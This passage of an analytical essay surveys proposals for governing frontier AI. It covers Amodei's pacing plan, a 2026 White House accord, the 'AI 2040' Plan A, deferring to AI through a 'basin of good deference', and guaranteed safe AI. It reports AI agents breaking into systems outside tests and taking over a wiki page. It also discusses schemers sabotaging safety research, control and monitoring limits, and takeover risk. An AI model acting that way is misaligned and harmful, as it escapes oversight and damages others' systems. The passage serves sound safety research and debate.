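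3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. Its five principles are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also let the government block training that was too risky. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

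Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which one careful company can change how the others behave. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This works best if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he concedes that the company has made many mistakes in balancing the two.

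For now, Anthropic's own speed limit is 14 days. It is also delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks for its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is appalled by the promise. He had already compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h, when the only sensible choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the slower speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

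A rough calculation supports Häggström about the 14 days, though less clearly about the proposed law. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

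Amodei's optimism also needs more support than he gives it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". Careful work can keep the risk very small if the remaining problems are mostly ones of care, like contamination in a factory, but not if a basic piece of knowledge is missing. Pachocki says we are missing such a piece, a theory of how trained behaviour generalises.

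### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Accord covers the most advanced current models, whether or not they are close to superintelligence.

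It asks companies for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

| Layer | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
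| External checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Even the libertarian Cato Institute has reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

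The Accord is part of a decision procedure, in the sense used earlier. It names people who should look for problems, but none of its four layers requires anyone to slow down or specifies what finding should stop a training run. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended even when the monitoring is too weak for the model. Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This gives the Accord too much credit, since an outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may have far less access than an employee.

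### Resilience and the pace of institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also favour learning along the way, but they start from a different view of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, connect the model to its records and settle who is liable for mistakes.

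They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which fits Pachocki's remark about abilities that are easy to measure.

They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives an example. A model that writes a persuasive email can't easily distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters may protect people better than a more restrictive model would. Such defences also work against models built without safety measures.

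OpenAI provides evidence on both sides. Its agents do three times as many days' work as its researchers, but some researchers use them far more than others. Kahn reports that in August the median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on agents while the top tenth spent at least $7,000, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in. If habits are slow to change at OpenAI, they will probably change even more slowly at a hospital. But recursive self-improvement requires only a few companies to change their habits, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption offered no protection against them.

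### Slowing down when others might not

Pachocki admits that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is consistent with the companies' approach, which is to slow down when confidence is low. But the success of that approach now depends on whether they actually slow down.

They have done so to a small extent. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has its waiting period and its six weeks. Pachocki says OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the attack, after giving the model the company's highest rating for cybersecurity risk. On the day of the Accord, it also launched products meant to make AI more independent.

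The larger slowdowns proposed so far need other parties to cooperate. Two of Amodei's three steps need rivals or foreign governments to join. Scientific American reports that an earlier idea from Anthropic, a "global coordination mechanism" modelled loosely on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, would have needed all the leading labs to take part and a credible way to check on them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says America can't pause because China won't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator who accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

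Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the leading company. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject the rules, since a waiting period also delays the leader's best model. Amodei asks for legislation in his November essay, and legislators could adopt his five principles but choose much longer waits than he would.

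### Dissent inside the companies

Some of the people doing this work have lost faith in it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

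Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, but he publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", he wrote in a post quoted by Axios, adding that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one.

A supporter of learning by building can accept the first half of that, because the approach starts without a complete plan, but the second half is harder to accept. People who work step by step need some way to tell whether they are making progress, and the person best placed to judge this at Anthropic isn't sure that they are. Resignations are weaker evidence, since people who are content with a company's safety work and stay rarely make the news. But outsiders can see little of what happens inside these companies, so they have reason to listen when insiders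 complain. On the day the companies signed the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, as Basu recounts.

### Whether partial safety makes the eventual failure worse

Three philosophers have a stranger objection. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. They argue that safety work on AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

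1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous every year.

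A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose that AI has the same chance *h* of failing each year, and that its power starts at 1 and is multiplied by *g* every year. Its expected power at the first failure is then

*h* / (1 − (1 − *h*)*g*)

as long as (1 − *h*)*g* is less than 1. If power grows 20% a year and the chance of failure is 50%, the answer is 1.25. Safety work that halves the chance to 25% doubles the answer to 2.5. The failure comes later on average, when AI is more powerful.

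One reply is that the chance of failure could fall over time. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, there is about an 81% chance that AI never fails, and the first premise is false. The companies hope for this. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. All safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Using AI to strengthen the defences may not help. If its ability to protect and its ability to harm grow together, even a brief period when the second exceeds the first could be disastrous, and the later that happens, the worse it will be.

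These difficulties are real, but they don't show that failure is certain. They are most serious for anyone who expects AI to grow more powerful without limit and safety to keep up indefinitely.

The formula also suggests another solution. If power stops growing, *g* is 1, and the expected power at the first failure is 1 whatever the value of *h*. Safety work then delays the failure without making it worse. In the philosophers' story, the only choice is whether to give the climber chalk, but someone could also tell her to stay where she is until she has a rope. The argument therefore supports slowing down at least as strongly as it supports giving up on safety. It applies most strongly against companies that use each improvement in safety as a reason to immediately build something more powerful.

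The resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose is one way to challenge the second premise. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply "mitigation". It seems promising against cyberattacks, but much less so against a superintelligence that could get around the defences.

Another reply, closer to the companies' own view, is that small failures teach people how to avoid big ones. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it is far from a failure in the philosophers' sense, and it has already changed what Amodei proposes and how OpenAI trains its models. But other people can learn only from failures they hear about. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models got into systems outside a test. Kahn reports that OpenAI did not disclose another case, in which its agents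 took over a page on a German wiki. In September the company still had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents, although it told Axios it was working on one.

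## The case for stopping at human level and using that AI to prepare

Another proposal is to build AI about as capable as top human experts, stop there for years, and use its labour to work out how to go further. Millions of copies of such a system could do far more safety research than people could alone, and proponents hope that people could still contain it. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion under many of his assumptions, but with a pause of months or a few years.

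The most detailed version of this case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six authors released in July 2026. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier written *AI 2027*, in which a race between AI companies ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't expect governments to follow. The later events in the scenario are the group's prediction of what would happen if governments did follow it. In its announcement, the group calls the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

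### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. A series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that it has lost control of the race, but it fears that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone. In 2029 it offers China a joint system of regulation, and China accepts.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why this might be believable. Kokotajlo's group assumes that America acts wisely, but tries to have every other country follow its own interests. China has its own fears about disruption and extinction. It is also behind in AI, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

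Companies resume building more capable models in January 2030 under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable new AI systems may be during a given period. The two governments raise it together. Companies still train the models and sell access to them, but they do so in data centres that both countries can inspect, and they must publish their research. Dozens of companies around the world catch up as a result. The group wants this partly because it fears that even a well-aligned superintelligence would otherwise leave a handful of people in charge of everyone else.

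Around 2035 the ceiling on AI capability almost stops rising, with AI at the level of top human experts on nearly all tasks. Few people would find the years around this pause slow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, reports that American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, enough to multiply it about sixty times. The reviewer expects 30% to 60% a year. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Everyone receives a share of the gains as a "citizen's dividend".

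Meanwhile, a huge number of AIs work on alignment. By 2038 it has become a science, with standard ways of training an AI to be honest. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs the final say over a few matters of survival. For example, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy. The AIs begin to build superintelligence soon afterwards.

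Two years is very little time for the public to understand such a change, let alone agree to it. Alexander says the last step is that fast mainly for the sake of the story. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure superintelligence was safe.

### Finding the chips

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

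They would trace the chips much as Scher and colleagues propose, through factory inspections, sales records and electricity use. New chips are easier to trace, because the few companies that design the most advanced ones and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or places under their strong influence. Each side would also need equipment that shows what the other's chips are doing, which Alexander says would take a year or two to develop. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to start preparing ways to verify an agreement.

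The AI Futures Project estimates from modelling that the search would locate 98.5% of existing chips, but nobody has attempted such a search. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, says in *Plan A*, a list of open questions, that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The group calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to start its own intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid recursive self-improvement. Another of the group's estimates allows a rough check. Larsen says that with ten times less computing power, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower. If that pattern continues, having *C* times less computing power slows it by a factor of

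6^(log₁₀ *C*)

The hidden chips provide about 67 times less computing power than the country's full stock, so progress that would take a year with all the chips would take 26 years with the hidden ones. This assumes that progress slows by a factor of 6 for each tenfold cut in computing power. The group's 80% range for that factor is 3.5 to 8, which gives about 10 to 44 years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a safe minimum.

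Better algorithms could shorten it a lot, and a secret project could read all the research that the legitimate companies have to publish. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress now cuts the computation needed to train an equally capable AI to a third each year. If that continued, within four years 1.5% of the chips could train an AI that had required all of them at the start. Plan A therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Regulators would ban the use of algorithms they considered too dangerous, and most gains in capability would come from adding chips, which a secret project would struggle to get.

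In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader worries that somebody will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so that inspecting data centres would achieve little. He would restrict what researchers may publish about AI, as the United States has done for radar and nuclear weapons. Someone from the scenario's side replies that this might be worthwhile with enough political will, but that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader points out that officials in Washington and Beijing would still know about the algorithm, and either government could then run a superintelligence in secret.

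The group's other defence is that such breakthroughs are rare. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's survey of responses, says there is a low base rate of sudden design improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading companies use. History is only moderately reassuring. The transformer cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, far short of the 67 that a secret project would have to make up, but two improvements of that size would almost be enough. Past rates may also be a poor guide to a decade in which millions of expert-level AIs can do research.

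### If the deal breaks down

Past arms control agreements suggest that the deal would not last forever. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo's group accepts this and wants to finish within a decade or so. Its reason is that a longer pause makes it more likely that the deal collapses, that a hidden project succeeds, or that something unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war, happens first.

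In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that waiting also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets the number of chips grow. By the group's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as at the start of the decade, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Using the group's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, Davidson calculates that one would be 25 times faster in 2033 and around 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

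The last figure is too uncertain to take literally, because it extends a rough rule across four orders of magnitude. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave other countries very little time to react. A cheating government could also immediately start using forbidden algorithms that had already been published.

The plan would deter cheating with a threat to destroy computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in a place such as Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to continue. If either government cheated, the other could shut down the cheater's chips and bomb its data centres.

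Davidson mainly doubts whether anyone would carry out the threat. A country that launches nuclear weapons expects to be hit back, so each side has a reason not to start. But if the United States broke the AI deal, China would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace the American chips, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

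China might not improve its position. In the scenario, by 2040 it has more than half as much computing power as the United States. But both countries also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, and China's stockpile is only a tenth the size of America's. Destroying all the chips outside storage would therefore put China much further behind. It would have a good reason to follow through only if it was convinced that an American intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe for China too.

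Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI an enormous decision when the plan is meant to keep such decisions from AI until people can trust it. He would rather stop making more chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He argues that it would be easy to add chips later if that went badly, whereas governments would be very reluctant to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of them. But algorithms leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do, and more efficient models may reason in ways that people can't read.

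Larsen agrees that a version of Plan A that limits computing power is worth developing and says it could be easier to enforce. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies differently, arguing that the danger depends less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on how much people know about alignment when it starts. Ten more years of research would reduce that danger, as long as the country that broke the deal took the time to use it.

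This objection matters more if the risk without the deal is low. If extinction is 99% likely anyway, Davidson says, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. He still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound.

### The other plans

Kokotajlo's group also describes what might happen with less or more political will. The plans differ mainly in who is prepared to act and how much time that allows for safety work.

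| Plan | Who is prepared to do what | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China enforce a joint limit | About a decade |
| B | The US government sabotages China's AI programme and uses the lead for safety | As long as the sabotage keeps China behind |
| C | A responsible company in the lead accepts large costs to reduce the risk, without a treaty or sabotage | Part of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
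| D | The leading company keeps racing and its safety staff can't stop it | Little or none |
| S | Governments halt all progress at the frontier | At least a few years, with no fixed end |

Hamamoto (2026) labels Plan B "Fight China" in *What Is AI 2040?*. The plan could provide more time without China's consent, but it would also give China a strong reason to strike back or hide its work.

Plan S is close to the prohibition that Scher and colleagues propose. Depending on the version, research could resume once there is progress in alignment, a reliable lie detector, or a way to make people more intelligent. The group calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. In its version, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks that a taboo would not be enough, and that governments would need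 intrusive surveillance to slow research that much. A halt would also make a secret project more valuable, because its rivals would not be making progress.

The group knows that Plan A may never happen. Kokotajlo told Axios, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "we think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen. President Trump opposes any international scheme for governing AI, so Plans C and D look closer to the present situation.

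### The minimum level for a handoff

Every plan for continuing to build AI eventually leads to a handoff, when people let AI systems manage the development and safety of later AI systems. The AIs would then do nearly all the research, deal with outside threats, and make the strategic decisions.

Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt discuss when to do this in an alignment roadmap that supplements the scenario. It covers Plan C, in which a company has only a few months to spare. They call the roadmap "a very rough draft" and think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows their advice.

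They recommend pausing at the lowest capability level at which a handoff could work. An AI reaches this level when its general abilities would be enough for a handoff if it were also aligned, perhaps after narrow improvements to particular skills. It must at least be able to take over AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. An AI at this level could still be completely untrustworthy, and the company would use the pause to change that.

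A human-level AI would be a better research assistant than a weaker one, and studying it would tell people more about the dangerous systems to come. Waiting until human level to stop makes most sense if the risk before that point is fairly low compared with the risk after it. Going further makes an AI harder to align and contain, and brings less benefit once the AI can already do all the necessary work. At that point, research would probably go only as fast as people could follow and check it.

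In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt puts the right level of capability at about that of top human experts. He says AIs with no better judgement than these experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. At 30 times the speed, each copy would do the equivalent of two and a half years of work in a month.

People can control an AI they don't trust only up to some level of capability, and that level may be below the minimum needed for a handoff. If it is, a company that waits until the handoff level to pause will already have built an AI it can't control. Under Plan C, Larsen and Greenblatt would accept some of this risk in exchange for more time at the end. A government with a decade available could stop at a lower level and wait for better controls. That assumes people can hold AI at a chosen level, which many researchers dispute.

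The two don't expect companies to do this. They think companies will go past the minimum too quickly and then hand off too late, because managers will want to stay involved. The managers would still be in charge on paper, but the work would move too fast for them to follow.

### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs to take over this work, even if they are imperfect, could be good enough to improve themselves and their successors. He calls this condition the "basin of good deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a marble rolls towards the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the AIs it builds are more so.

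The idea extends an older one, that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct, retrain or shut it down. Greenblatt adds competence and wisdom because an AI with excellent intentions could still build a dangerous successor by mistake.

The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. The first AI has to be in the basin, and any AI in the basin has to build a successor that is in it too. If both are true, every later generation is safe. Each generation must satisfy several conditions for the second part to hold:

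1. It remains corrigible to the people or institution it answers to, and doesn't try to seize power.
2. It does good alignment research, including on questions where nobody can check the answers.
3. It stops its successors' judgement from falling behind their other abilities.
4. It deals with outside dangers in time, such as a rival's misaligned AI or an engineered virus.
5. It chooses well between building something stronger and waiting.

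Suppose the fourth generation of AI is honest but overconfident about one part of alignment theory. It trains the fifth with a subtle flaw, and its tests miss the flaw because they rest on the same mistaken theory. The fifth generation then designs the training and tests for the sixth, and passes on the flaw through the same process that would have passed on good alignment. By this time, people have stopped doing the work themselves and may not be able to spot the problem.

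Small chances of this add up. If each generation independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 20 in a row go well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With a 5% chance of going wrong, that falls to about 36%. The basin is supposed to prevent this by making each generation better at the task than the last, so the chance of failure keeps falling. But the task also gets harder as the AIs become more capable, so the chance of failure could just as easily rise.

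The AIs would also need enough time. Greenblatt describes the extra effort that safety takes as a tax on capabilities research. If the next generation takes a month of that research, a 50% tax means that keeping it in the basin takes about two more weeks. He thinks the tax could be negligible, but he also considers a case in which safety takes ten times as much effort as capabilities. That would add ten months, during which a rival might overtake the company under Plan C. The AIs might be able to gain more time, for instance by helping to negotiate an agreement or by giving their safety methods to rivals.

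Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to enter. If the first AIs start well inside it, he tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. Nobody has evidence from real systems for this figure, and it applies only after the first handoff has gone well.

### Using untrusted AI for safety research

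The first handoff is the hardest part, because AIs that people don't yet trust would do much of the research meant to show that people can trust them. A misaligned AI might deliberately hide a mistake in work that looks convincing. An AI with no bad intentions might still tell researchers what they want to hear.

Greenblatt's analysis of the basin mostly leaves this problem aside. He assumes that the first AIs are not "schemers", AIs that secretly work against the people they pretend to help. He acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty and needs separate work. His 90% figure therefore applies only if much of the problem has already been solved.

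Alexander, who supports the scenario, replies that AIs at the level of top experts would still be fairly close to current ones, so methods that mostly work today might mostly work on them. If those methods fail, safety during the pause depends on containing and monitoring the AIs. Greenblatt, another supporter, adds that trust can grow in stages. People might rely on AIs for one kind of task while still making the strategic decisions themselves, and hand over more as the evidence improves.

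Trusting AIs in stages reduces the circularity. People can safely use an untrusted AI for work that is hard to do but easy to check, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from a known liar after checking every line. Containment helps much less with the circularity. It may stop a misaligned AI from escaping, but the AI can still give its researchers a bad theory of alignment, which they might use to build its successor. The danger depends largely on how well people can check such research, and Greenblatt expects the most important work to be open-ended and conceptual, with no reliable way to check the results.

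The group also hopes for AI lie detectors, which in the scenario become reliable in 2037, two years into the pause. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives this about a 70% chance of happening in time. But a lie detector would not catch an AI that mistakenly believed it was aligned. People in the scenario also make deals with misaligned AIs, rewarding them for cooperating, and the reviewer asks why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their promises.

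In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophical questions to handle the handoff, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The reply was that Plan A gives a great many people years of access to AIs at about human level, so they would have much more time to find the AIs' philosophical mistakes than anyone would under Plan C.

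## The case for building only systems whose safety can be proved or designed in

Most people who want to wait, learn while building, or pause at human level expect superintelligence to come from today's kind of training, which doesn't let an AI's makers look up its goals. A fourth group sees that kind of training as the problem and would build only systems whose makers can show in advance why the systems won't do serious harm.

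Some proponents want mathematical guarantees of safety like those engineers already have for a few aircraft controllers. Bengio wants an AI that estimates what is true but has no goals of its own. Aguirre would stop any one system from being highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They would rather follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of bridges has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

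A guaranteed safe AI would come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Suppose a controller fills a water tank whose level must never rise above 100 cm. Once a minute it reads a gauge and decides whether to open the inlet valve for the next minute. In the world model, the gauge is wrong by at most 1 cm, an open valve raises the level by at most 4 cm a minute, and a closed valve doesn't raise it at all. The controller's only rule is to keep the valve closed whenever the gauge reads 95 cm or more.

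The proof has two cases. Suppose the level is at most 100 cm at the start of some minute. If the gauge reads less than 95, the true level is below 96, so it stays below 100 even with the valve open. If the gauge reads 95 or more, the controller closes the valve and the level can't rise. Either way the level is still at most 100 cm a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

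Testers could never establish this by observation, because they would have to watch the tank forever. The proof also holds no matter what controls the valve below 95 cm. Even a neural network that nobody understands could control it, as long as a simple override closes the valve at 95 cm. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues accept any method of training the AI, provided the verifier can show that its behavior meets the specification.

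But the proof applies only to the mathematical model of the tank. If the valve jams open or the gauge sticks at 60, the tank can overflow even if the proof is correct. The specification also covers only overflow, so a controller that leaves the tank empty during a fire would satisfy it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for a faulty model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps still holds with probability of at least

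(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guarantee over the 525,600 minutes in a year is only about 59%. Raising it to 99.9% would require cutting that chance to about one in 500 million. Engineers would have to get that figure from experience with valves and gauges, so the guarantee still depends on testing.

### Proofs about the physical world

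In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that for the most serious dangers from AI, nobody will soon have a model of the world accurate enough to prove safety. One of his examples is the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

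Dickson also criticises a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that come with proofs of safety. He says a verifier would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

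One reader called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a fair reply for smallpox, since biologists know its sequence and can put it on a list, but it doesn't help with a virus that an AI has just invented. Proof works best when someone can write down what must not happen, and a superintelligence would be dangerous partly because it could do harm in ways nobody had thought of.

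The same difficulty arises in software, even though its surroundings are much easier to model. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a reader who likes the idea of programs that carry their own proofs asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Even ordinary messages might trigger one, so the verifier would need to know about every bug in every machine the program could reach. A ban on contacting other machines is easy to specify, but it would make many programs useless.

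Omohundro replied that engineers can design a system that is easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they already have. His aim is to protect software, chips and cryptography from attack by AI. Another reader objected that an unaligned AI could build its own equipment out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to people who think the world is too complicated to model. An AI that could reliably carry out elaborate plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models are possible too. But this isn't enough for verification, because a verifier has to rule out every plan that would work, while an attacker needs only one. People would also have to understand the verifier's model well enough to trust it, and the AI's own model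 might be as unreadable as the rest of its weights.

Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least requires people to write them down. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

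### Computer-checked proofs by AI

Until recently, even the verifier seemed out of reach for large systems because experts took so long to write formal proofs. That has changed quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents had taken 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents' work exposed mostly minor errors in it.

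Proof checking helps the case for guaranteed safe AI. People can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust at all, because the program that checks the proof may be only a few hundred lines long. An AI could therefore design a controller, a chip or an operating system and supply the proof with it.

But mathematicians don't need to specify harm or model the world. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Everyone agrees on what this means, and it makes no claim about the physical world. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will not harm anyone" as precisely. The proofs haven't made specifying harm or modelling the world any easier, and those two tasks are now most of the problem.

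AI can help with specifications too, for instance by finding cases where two candidate versions give different results, but people still have to decide which version is right. Making proofs easier to produce could even make a bad specification more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI optimises for that stand-in. An AI that can prove things easily can search through many more designs, and may find one that provably meets the specification but is still harmful.

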